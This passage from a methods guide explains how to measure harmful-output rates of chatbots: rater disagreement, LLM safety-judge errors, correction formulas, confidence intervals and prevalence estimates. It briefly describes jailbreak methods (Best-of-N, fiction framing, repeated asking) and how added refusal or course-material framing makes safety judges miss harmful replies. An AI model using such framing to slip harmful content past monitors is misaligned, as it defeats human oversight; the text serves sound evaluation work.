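Raters with professional training can also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 chatbot responses about mental health. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 means perfect consistency and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they differed on how much risk to tolerate and how directive a chatbot should be. Some were consistently stricter than others, so averaging scores from more raters would have hidden the disagreement without resolving it. However, the psychiatrists were rating the quality of care, which is broader than whether a reply encourages suicide.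 Raters with a narrow definition would probably agree more often.

When harm is rare, even a little disagreement between labelers can greatly change the measured violation rate. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 outputs. One marks 30 as harmful, the other marks 50, and 20 are marked by both. They agree on 960 outputs, or 96%, but the violation rate is 2% if both people must mark an output as harmful and 6% if one is enough.

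Arbitration is one way to settle such cases. In the DeepMind study, raters had to explain their ratings. If two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations before giving a rating. The researchers kept all three ratings so that readers could see where people had disagreed. A tester can do the same and report the rate before and after arbitration.

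### How reliable automated judges are

Ofcom's *Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024) shows how the older classifiers could fail. Ofcom tested two of them on social media comments that people had already labelled for hate speech. One was Google's Perspective API, the classifier researchers used most often, and the other was HateXplain, which academics had trained on very similar comments.

HateXplain and Perspective were each right about nearly four in five of the comments they flagged, but HateXplain found 78% of the hate speech and Perspective found only 13%. Someone who checked only the flagged comments would have thought the two classifiers equally good. Perspective also did worse on comments about Hispanic people than on comments about refugees, so its results could have misled anyone comparing hatred against different groups. HateXplain had an advantage because the test comments were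 similar to its training data, and Ofcom warned that Perspective might do better on other data. Ofcom advised researchers to have people label a small sample of their own data before trusting any classifier.

Language models have since taken over much of this work. They handle context better, but their verdicts can still depend on how a reply sounds. Zhou and colleagues took 600 replies, half harmful and half refusals, and added a sentence or two before or after each. They then compared the verdicts of eight automated judges with and without the added text.

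Most judge models hardly reacted to most of the text added to replies, but some had serious weaknesses. When "I can't help with that" and a hypothetical framing were placed before a harmful reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "harmful" verdicts to "safe", while a Claude model changed only 0.4%. Llama Guard 4 changed 12.3% when the added text presented the reply as material for a university course. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was barely affected by any addition. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a shorter set of rules that told it to ignore tone and grade only usable harmful content, its rate of changed verdicts fell from 19.9% to 1.7%.

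Even without the additions, all eight judges agreed on only 55.5% of the replies. That figure overstates how much judges disagree, since one was a crude program that looked for refusal phrases. But it shows how much a published violation rate can depend on the judge.

*Know Thy Judge*, an earlier paper by Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), reports the same kind of weakness. Changing the style of outputs made a judge miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful ones. Deliberately altering the outputs could make some judges miss every harmful one.

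New attacks on a model can also make the judge that scores its outputs less accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four safety judges with human labels on outputs from several attack methods. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did little better than chance. On some requests, they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label, so a majority vote would not have helped.

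The sample was unusually difficult. People had labelled only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged, so most of the obvious refusals were missing. The same judges would do much better on an ordinary set of outputs. The finding matters most for attack success rates, particularly when an attack makes repeated attempts. Best-of-N, for example, tries up to 10,000 slight variations of a prompt and succeeds if the judge flags any of the outputs. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 100, 500 attempts on a perfectly safe model have a 99% chance of producing at least one "success". In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least successful once the researchers accounted for false alarms. A tester using a method like this should have a person confirm each success before counting it.

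A language model asked to apply a legal category may not follow the definition it receives. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 LLM judges with different written definitions of unsafe content. The judges were about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one. Changing the definition, for example to make every mention of sexual content unsafe and every mention of self-harm safe, should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but only about 5% changed.

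The judges could follow unfamiliar rules. When the definition made only ball sports unsafe, most labelled every sports example correctly. But they struggled when a definition conflicted with what they had learned about safety in training. For instance, a language model trained to treat explicit stories as unsafe may flag them as pornography in a test under the Online Safety Act, which doesn't count text alone as pornography.

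Alloula and colleagues partly remedied this by asking the judges to sort content into "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", with the same definitions. The judges became more than twice as responsive to changes in the rules. Explaining recent slang in the instructions also modestly improved accuracy. The tester can check a judge by giving it pairs of outputs that differ only in a legally relevant way, such as whether a sexual scene is in words or pictures.

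Published rates of agreement with experts can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. *MHSafeEval* compared a language model's judgements with those of two experts on 100 counselling conversations and found agreement of 77.9% to 86.8%. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39.

For example, suppose an expert calls 85 of 100 conversations harmful, and a judge flags 90, including 80 of the 85. They agree on 85 conversations, but two people who picked 85 and 90 at random would agree on about 78, so the kappa is only 0.32. The judge also flagged 10 of the 15 harmless conversations, so it would be almost useless on a set where most conversations were harmless.

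An error rate calculated over all ratings can make missed harm look rarer than it is. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports 1,350 comparisons between a language model judge's ratings and clinicians' ratings. The judge underestimated serious risk in 61 of them (4.5%) and overestimated it in 53 (3.9%). It gave its most serious rating about 22% of the time. If the clinicians gave that rating equally often, they would have given it in about 294 comparisons, and the judge would have missed about 21% of those.

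### Correcting the rate for the judge's mistakes

To correct a violation rate for the judge's errors, a tester needs to know the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 misses 20% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

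The flagged outputs are a mixture of harmful ones that the judge caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Moving the last term to the other side and dividing gives the correction:

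true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how many people have a disease based on an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge whether answers are correct, and it works the same way for judging whether outputs are harmful.

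Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 400 of 10,000 outputs, or 4%. The estimated true rate of harmful outputs is (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), which is 0.02 / 0.78, or about 2.6%.

Of the 10,000 outputs, about 256 are harmful. The judge catches about 205 of these and misses 51. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,744 harmless outputs, or about 195. Nearly half of its flags are therefore false alarms, despite its low error rate on harmless outputs, because harmless outputs far outnumber harmful ones.

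The estimate is very sensitive to specificity. The table keeps the 400 flags and the sensitivity of 0.80.

| Specificity | False alarms among the 400 flags | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 96 | 3.8% |
| 0.98 | 195 | 2.6% |
| 0.97 | 296 | 1.3% |
| 0.96 | 400 | 0% |

At a specificity of 0.96, a model that never produced anything harmful would get 400 flags, so the flags are not evidence of harm. At any lower specificity, the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible and usually means the specificity figure is wrong for these outputs. Sensitivity matters less here. With specificity at 0.98, raising sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.90 only lowers the estimate from 2.9% to 2.3%.

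When harm is common, missed harmful outputs outnumber false alarms, so the correction raises the estimated rate instead of lowering it. If the same judge flagged 40% of the outputs in an adversarial test, the estimated true rate would be 48.7%. With these error rates, the judge overstates any true rate below about 9% and understates any above it. Uncorrected results would therefore overstate the danger of ordinary use and understate how often deliberate attacks succeed.

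### Measuring the judge's errors

To measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a random sample of the outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must include unflagged outputs, because any harmful outputs the judge missed are among them.

Suppose the tester randomly selects 200 of the 400 flagged outputs and 1,500 of the 9,600 unflagged ones for people to label. They find 103 harmful outputs in the flagged sample and 8 in the unflagged sample. To estimate the number of harmful outputs in each full group, the tester multiplies the flagged count by 2 and the unflagged count by 6.4, because each labelled output represents that many outputs in its group.

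| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 206 | 194 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 51 | 9,549 | 9,600 |
| Total | 257 | 9,743 | 10,000 |

The sensitivity is 206 / 257, or 0.80, and the specificity is 9,549 / 9,743, or 0.98. Without scaling up, the raw counts would give a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.94, and the formula would then produce a negative rate. The missed harm in this example is estimated from only 8 outputs, so the tester must also report the sampling error.

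The table already gives the true rate, 257 in 10,000, without the formula. An automated judge does not always make an estimate more precise. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges on a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbots. For the same number of human labels, none of them gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. But if harm is rare, a judge is useful for deciding which outputs people should check. If people had labelled 1,700 outputs chosen at random from all 10,000, they would have found about 44 harmful ones. They found 111 by concentrating on flagged outputs instead.

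The formula is most useful for later tests, when the tester reuses the judge's error rates on new outputs. Suppose the judge flags 3% of outputs from a new version of the chatbot, down from 4% for the old one. With the same error rates, the estimated true rate of harmful outputs falls from 2.6% to 1.3%. It halves, even though the share of flagged outputs falls by only a quarter.

Correcting a judge's results for its known error rates works only if those rates also hold for the new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that they may not. The study compared two models' answers to exam questions and measured each judge by its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is the denominator in the correction formula. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error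 in the numerator by about eleven. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models produced a confident result in favor of the wrong model.

The problem seen with exam answers could also arise with harmful content, because a new version of a chatbot can easily change its tone, and the work on style suggests that tone can mislead a judge. People should therefore label a fresh sample for each new model, and a separate one for each category of harm. The tester should also record who labelled each sample and how they settled disagreements, because their labels count as correct in the formula.

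A result of zero flags needs the same check, because the judge may be unable to recognise the harm the model produced. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, found that the correction fails when there are no flags, and that only independent labels from people can put a limit on the true rate. If a judge flags none of 10,000 outputs, people should label a random sample before the developer reports a rate of zero.

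## Calculating a rate and its margin of error

After judging the outputs, a tester can calculate the violation rate, which is the number of harmful outputs divided by the number judged, on a stated set of prompts. When the prompts are deliberate attempts to obtain harmful content, this fraction is called the attack success rate.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates usually give the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal is one harmful request, such as asking for a guide to making a phishing website, and the attacker may get hundreds of attempts at it.

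### Four rates from the same answers

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to a chatbot ten times each, and 60 of the 1,000 answers are harmful. Those 60 answers come from 20 of the requests. Two requests get a harmful answer every time, and the other 18 get 40 between them. On the first attempt, 7 of the 100 requests get a harmful answer.

| What counts as a success | Calculation | Rate |
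|---|---|---|
| Each harmful answer | 60 of 1,000 answers | 6% |
| A harmful answer on the first attempt | 7 of 100 requests | 7% |
| At least one harmful answer in ten attempts | 20 of 100 requests | 20% |
| Ten harmful answers in ten attempts | 2 of 100 requests | 2% |

All four rules are correct. The first two estimate what happens when somebody asks once, and the third estimates what happens when they keep asking. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of how reliably attacks work, uses the fourth to find attacks that succeed every time.

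Mixing up these rates can produce very misleading comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival. The new attack made 392 attempts at each request, while the rival made one. With 392 independent attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks better. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that hides it in a science-fiction story. The rewriting attack was ahead by 32 percentage points when it was allowed up to 25 answers per request and the story attack was allowed one. When each was allowed five, the rewriting attack was behind by 50 points. The second comparison also reduced the rewriting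 attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

A tester can also inflate a rate by trying 20 attack templates and reporting only the result for the best one. Some templates will do well by luck on any particular set of requests, so the tester should rerun the best template on new requests.

A report of the result therefore needs to describe the prompts, the number of attempts at each, the system's settings and the rule for success. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example where the unit being counted is unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported 4 harmful cases on 328 prompts, but the model had answered each prompt five times. If the 4 cases are prompts with at least one harmful answer, there could be 4 to 20 harmful answers in 1,640, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%.

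### The margin of error

Suppose 12 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, a measured violation rate of 1.2%. Suppose also that the trials are independent, meaning that knowing the result of one does not help predict the others. Another 1,000 prompts of the same kind might have given 8 harmful outputs or 17. The true rate is the rate the tester would find with an unlimited supply of such prompts.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the usual textbook method, which starts from the standard error:

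standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of trials)

Here it is 0.34 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 1.2% gives an interval of 0.5% to 1.9%.

The textbook method works well for the large tests of ability that Miller mostly discusses, but poorly when there are few harmful outputs. If there are none, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty. With 1 to 3 harmful outputs in 1,000, the interval extends below zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

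They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which compared methods on small AI evaluations, also recommends Wilson for yes-or-no results. Writing p for the measured rate, n for the number of trials and z for 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a rate of 12 in 1,000 (1.2%), the interval is about 0.7% to 2.1%. It extends further above 1.2% than below it, which makes sense because a rate cannot be negative.

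A measured rate is more precise when more prompts are tested. A rate of 1.2% has an interval of 0.4% to 3.5% if it comes from 3 harmful outputs in 250, and 1.0% to 1.4% if it comes from 120 in 10,000. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many prompts.

The interval accounts only for chance. Mistakes by the judge and any differences between the test prompts and what real users write add further uncertainty.

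### When no output is harmful

If none of 3,000 independent outputs is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. The calculation starts from the chance of a clean result. If the true rate is p, each output has a chance of 1 − p of being harmless, and the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

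Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and:

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n outputs finds no harmful ones, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three". With 3,000 outputs, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of finding no harmful outputs would be less than 5%. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% at the upper end, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n, or 0.12%. The tester should therefore say which version they used.

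Drug researchers use the rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, also advises asking how thoroughly the trial looked for it. A tester should ask the same about a judge that has flagged nothing.

The rule also applies to parts of a test. If the tester spread the 3,000 prompts evenly over Ofcom's 18 kinds of illegal harm, each kind had about 167 prompts. The limit for any one kind is 1.8%, compared with 0.1% for the whole test.

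Kaur calculates how often a model with a given true rate would pass a test without a single harmful output:

| True rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of such requests would almost always give at least one when tested on the full set, while a model with a rate of 0.1% would more often than not give none.

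Kaur argues from this that critics who call safety benchmarks worthless go too far. A clean result on 520 prompts is nearly 14 times as likely from a model with a true rate of 0.5% as from one with a rate of 1%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A benchmark can therefore give good evidence about a common harm even when it gives almost no evidence about a rare one.

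### Why variants add so little

When a language model rewords a tester's prompts, the results for different versions of the same prompt are not independent. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to hide an eating disorder from a parent, it will probably also refuse to explain how to hide one from a teacher.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the correlation within each group. At 0, the result for one variant says nothing about the others. At 1, every variant in a group gets the same result, and testing more than one is a waste of money. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published for surveys in 1965:

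design effect = 1 + (variants per group − 1) × correlation

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. Suppose the tester has 1,000 prompts, ten variants of each of 100 originals, and the correlation is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, and the effective sample size is 1,000/5.5, or about 182.

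If 12 of those 1,000 outputs were harmful, the rate would still be 1.2%, but the interval would widen from 0.7%–2.1% to roughly 0.3%–4.1%. If none were harmful, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1.6% instead of 0.3%. These are approximations. Kaur advises testers to report both the ordinary interval on the actual counts and one from a statistical model that allows for the groups.

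Adding more variants barely helps, as the table shows for a correlation of 0.5.

| Originals | Variants of each | Total prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The effective sample size can't exceed the number of originals divided by the correlation, however many variants the tester adds. With 100 originals and a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 200. Each new variant adds little information about the original request and none about requests that nobody wrote. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes the same limit when a model rates one item repeatedly.

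If the team in Ofcom's fictional eating disorder test had made its 10,000 prompts from 300 originals, and results for prompts from the same original had a correlation of 0.5, the estimated rate would have been about as precise as one from 580 independent prompts.

Correlations vary widely between studies. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation was about 0.26, so its 2,400 answers gave as much information as about 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions for each underlying rule, the correlation was around 0.9 and the design effect around 40. Neither measures harmful content, so a tester should estimate the correlation from their own results.

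A tester can avoid the formula by resampling whole groups. The tester draws 100 groups at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. After several thousand repetitions, the interval spans the middle 95% of these rates. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how models play games, used this method and got intervals a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals.

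Resampling is also unreliable when harm is rare. If no output in the test is harmful, every resampled rate is zero, so the calculated margin of error is zero too. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small, grouped tests, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups was reliable at every test size.

Variants are still useful for finding out which wordings get past a filter and whether a refusal depends on one particular word. But a tester who can afford 1,000 outputs and wants a precise rate should spend the money on more originals.

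### Asking again and again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot that refuses a request may answer it the next time. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of producing harmful content, the chance of at least one harmful output in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. A developer who reported only the 0.5% would understate how likely a persistent user is to obtain harmful content.

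Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to an old Llama 2 model 100 times each, without rewording or tricks. One judge scored how specific and convincing the answers were. It found at least one success for 25 of the 50 requests, though it had found none for the same unaltered requests in the study's main test. A cruder judge that checked only for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes, so part of any such increase may be false alarms.

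The formula can be badly wrong because requests differ in how likely they are to succeed. Suppose the average chance of success per attempt is 0.5%, but 1 request in 20 has a 10% chance and the others have none. After 100 attempts at each request, nearly all the vulnerable ones will have succeeded, so the success rate will be about 5%, not the 39% given by the formula.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that this spread can change while the average stays the same. They raised a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 attempts rose. This happened because more requests had moved from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which adds up over many attempts.

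A tester might try to allow for these differences by estimating a separate chance of success for each request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested this approach by using 100 attempts at each of 159 requests to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. The predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average and were usually too low. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated chance of zero, although it may well succeed in the next 900.

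Feng and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve to show how the chance of a successful attack varied across requests, which reduced the average error to 1.7 points. They also found that one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A ranking based on single attempts may therefore be wrong for people who keep trying.

Real attempts aren't independent either. A person learns from each refusal and changes the next message, which may raise the chance of success. The chatbot may also become more cautious as the conversation goes on, or the provider may suspend the account. Kaur therefore recommends treating an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes 100 messages, each shaped by the last reply. For a second trial, someone has to start again without knowing what worked.

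Testers shouldn't lower the temperature just to get steadier results. Miller warns that this changes the model's behaviour and can even make the overall rate less precise. The test should use the settings that users get. Testers can reasonably report the rate for one attempt and for a stated larger number of attempts, such as 10 or 100, that a determined user might make.

### When two models' rates are comparable

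According to Chouldechova and colleagues, attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the test measures each quantity accurately.

Comparing one model's rate over one attempt with another's over 50 attempts fails the first condition, however large the samples. A comparison between categories of harm usually fails it too. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of self-harm prompts and 8% of fraud prompts, it may be worse at handling fraud, or the fraud prompts may have been easier to exploit. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving one group a beginner's exam and another a graduate exam. Comparing categories makes more sense if both sets of prompts come from real use, because the rates then show which harm the chatbot produces more often in practice.

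The second condition can fail even if the tester treats both models identically, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

Some prompts don't measure harm. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten prompts that another study had used to test for prohibited political activity, and thought that answering would clearly break the provider's policy for only one of them. A model that answered all ten might be more helpful than one that refused, without being more dangerous.

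If both conditions hold, the tester still has to rule out chance. The best way to do this is to give both models the same prompts and compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose an old and a new version of a chatbot each answer the same 1,000 independent prompts about self-harm.

| | New version harmful | New version harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version harmful | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Old version harmless | 4 | 966 | 970 |
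| Total | 18 | 982 | 1,000 |

The rate fell from 3.0% to 1.8%. If the tester ignored the pairing, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from −0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, which includes zero. The paired interval from Miller's method runs from 0.3 to 2.1 points. It is narrower because some prompts are hard for both versions, and pairing removes that shared difficulty from the comparison.

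McNemar's test uses only the 20 prompts on which the versions differed. If the versions were equally safe, each of these prompts would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would happen about 1.2% of the time. This figure is the p-value, and researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 5% as statistically significant. If the prompts include variants of the same request, the tester should compare whole groups of them, because ten variants of one request could otherwise make up half of the 20.

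Comparisons without pairing need large samples. Kaur estimates that a two-sided test needs about 4,670 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is only 22.6%, even with a less demanding one-sided test.

A small test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that two models are equally safe. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, models with instructions for adapting failed a basic safety standard in 6 of 72 cases, compared with 1 of 72 without them. The p-value was 11.6%, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, so the instructions could have made no difference or raised the failure rate substantially.

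A developer releasing a new version often wants to show that it is no worse than the previous one. The tester can choose the largest acceptable increase in advance and check whether the interval rules out anything bigger. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of whether running a model with fewer of its parts active makes it less safe, set its limit at 3 percentage points. That limit would be far too large for a category whose rate is normally 1%, because a new version could pass with nearly four times that rate.

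### Testing many categories at once

If a tester compares two versions of a model on all 18 kinds of illegal harm, at least one difference will probably look significant by chance. If each comparison has a 5% risk of a false alarm and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. A developer that reported only the categories with significant improvements could make an unchanged model look safer.

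Holm's method, which both *SafeStart* and *PresenceBench* use, controls this risk. The tester orders the p-values from smallest to largest. With 18 categories, the smallest must be below 5%/18, or 0.28%, to count as significant. The next must be below 5%/17, and so on, and the tester stops at the first one that fails. In *PresenceBench*, the correction raised the p-value of 11.6% to 57.9%.

The self-harm result above, with a p-value of 1.2%, would not be significant after the correction if it were the smallest of 18 p-values. A split of 17 to 3 would have been just significant. The correction makes false alarms less likely but real changes easier to miss, and missing a category that has become more dangerous may be the more serious mistake.

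A sensible compromise is to choose two or three categories before the test, based on the decision the developer has to make, and apply Holm's method to those. If any other category changes unexpectedly, the tester can run a second test on it with new prompts, since reusing the old ones would repeat any chance effects from the first set of prompts.

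## Estimating how often real users meet harmful content

Prevalence is the share of real-world outputs, conversations or users that involve a given category of harmful content. A violation rate of 3% on test prompts doesn't mean that 3% of a chatbot's answers to real users are harmful, because testers choose prompts that are likely to elicit harmful answers, while most people ask about things like recipes, homework and spreadsheets. To estimate prevalence, a developer has to know what people ask for as well as how the system responds.

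*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks reveal little about what happens when people use AI in their own lives. Most benchmarks score one question and answer at a time, and some failures appear only after release or over a long period. The paper recommends red teaming to identify failures, and field testing, in which researchers study regular use, to find out how common those failures are.

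### Weighting test results by real use

Suppose a developer has measured violation rates for three kinds of request and knows each kind's share of its traffic. Multiplying each rate by the corresponding share and adding the results gives the prevalence.

| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Violation rate | Share × rate | Harmful outputs in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 99% | 0.01% | 0.0099% | 9,900 |
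| Sensitive requests | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.0045% | 4,500 |
| Deliberate misuse | 0.1% | 10% | 0.0100% | 10,000 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0244% | 24,400 |

The plain average of the three rates is 3.5%, more than 140 times the prevalence, because it counts deliberate misuse as a third of all traffic. A prevalence of 0.0244% still means 24,400 harmful outputs. Deliberate misuse makes up a thousandth of the traffic but produces 41% of these outputs. Ordinary use produces almost as many, and those go to people who weren't looking for anything harmful.

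The result is only as accurate as the figures used to calculate it. People who misuse a chatbot often disguise their requests, so the developer may underestimate their share. If that share were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the total would rise to about 34,400.

The rate for ordinary use is also hard to estimate. If the developer had tested 3,000 ordinary prompts and found no harmful outputs, the upper limit on the rate would be 0.1% by the rule of three. Ordinary use could then produce up to 99,000 harmful outputs, bringing the total to as many as 113,500. A developer that spends its whole budget on adversarial prompts will therefore have a very uncertain estimate of prevalence.

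### Sampling live traffic

A provider with a working service can skip the weighting by judging a random sample of real outputs. The sample contains each kind of request in its true proportion, including kinds nobody thought to test.

Because harm is rare, the sample has to be large. At a prevalence of 0.0244%, a sample of 10,000 outputs would contain two or three harmful ones, and a sample of 100,000 would contain about 24. Even with 24 harmful outputs, the 95% confidence interval for prevalence runs from 0.016% to 0.036%, or roughly 16,000 to 36,000 harmful outputs in 100 million.

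False alarms are a bigger problem in live traffic than in a test. The judge from the earlier worked example, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, would catch about 19 of the 24 harmful outputs and wrongly flag about 2,000 harmless ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations.

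Sampling real conversations seriously intrudes on users' privacy, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and crimes, and a random sample will include conversations with children. A provider can have software label the conversations and keep only the totals, but somebody has to read some of them to measure the software's mistakes. Removing names protects users only partly, because a long conversation can identify a person without naming them. Removing more detail might hide the user's age, which can affect whether an answer matters under the children's duties.

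A live sample also covers only one provider's service. It excludes any users or business customers whose conversations the provider has promised not to examine, and people with something to hide may prefer a service that makes that promise to all its users.

### OpenAI's figures on suicide risk

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* points out that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

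The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one counts users and the other counts messages, and only the figure for messages includes implicit signs.

OpenAI published similar estimates for two other risks. About 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Adding the three user percentages would overstate the total because some people showed signs of more than one risk.

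All these figures describe users' situations, so in the weighted calculation they would help a developer estimate how much of its traffic consists of sensitive requests. The developer would still need the share of those requests that get a harmful answer, and OpenAI published only the change in its own rate. It estimated that an update had cut by 65% the share of responses about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards. That could be a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

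OpenAI published a score for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, in which the updated model met its standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average real use. Multiplying the 9% failure rate by the 0.05% of messages that show signs of risk therefore wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how often users meet harmful content. OpenAI's standards are also broader than the legal definitions, so an answer that fails to suggest a helpline might fall short of them without encouraging suicide.

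OpenAI expected its estimates to change, perhaps substantially, as its definitions, methods and users changed. The estimates are now more than a year old, so another developer could use them as a rough starting point but should replace them with its own data as soon as it has any.

### Replayed conversations and volunteers

Before releasing a new version, a developer can send it messages that users sent to the old one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) suggests building test sets from past use like this, or running a small trial release. Replaying real messages also lets the developer compare two versions on the same requests.

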